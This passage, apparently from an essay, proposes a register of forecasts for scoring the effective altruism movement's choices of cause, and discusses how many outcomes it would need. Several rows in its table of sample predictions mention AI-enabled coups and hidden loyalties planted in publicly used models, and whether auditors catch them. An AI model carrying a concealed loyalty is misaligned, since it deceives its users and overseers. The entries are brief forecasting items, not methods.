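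The register would also need to list the problems that the movement considered and turned down, because without them nobody could count its misses. It would also force people to choose between causes. MacAskill admits that some of his new causes may turn out to be "damp squibs", but he has not said which ones he expects to fail. Another reader of his post wanted more work on ranking them.

These entries are examples of what it might contain:

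| Subject | Prediction to which forecasters would give a probability | Skill it would test |
|---|---|---|
| AI rights | By February 2031, a party in the national legislature of a G7 country promises legal protection for AI systems | Noticing what others will take up |
| AI character | By the end of 2027, two independent trials find that a model's character changes users' moral or political views | Noticing a real effect |
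| AI-enabled coups | By the end of 2028, an auditor finds a hidden loyalty in a model that the public uses | Timing |
| Auditing for hidden loyalties | By the end of 2028, auditors catch most of the loyalties that testers have planted in models on purpose | Choosing remedies |
| Large donors | By the end of 2030, prosecutors charge one of the movement's ten largest donors with fraud | Judging people |

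Such a register would take a long time to measure the likelihood ratio directly. To tell an 18% success rate from a 31% one with ordinary statistical confidence, scorers would need about 65 independent flagged problems with clear outcomes. The movement has flagged perhaps a few dozen so far, and most have no outcome yet. Shorter-range predictions would give results sooner, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their estimates of extinction risk.

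Effective altruists can make predictions about uptake come true by funding the uptake, so scorers should give more weight to results that the movement cannot easily influence, such as how immune cells react to a mirror-image protein.
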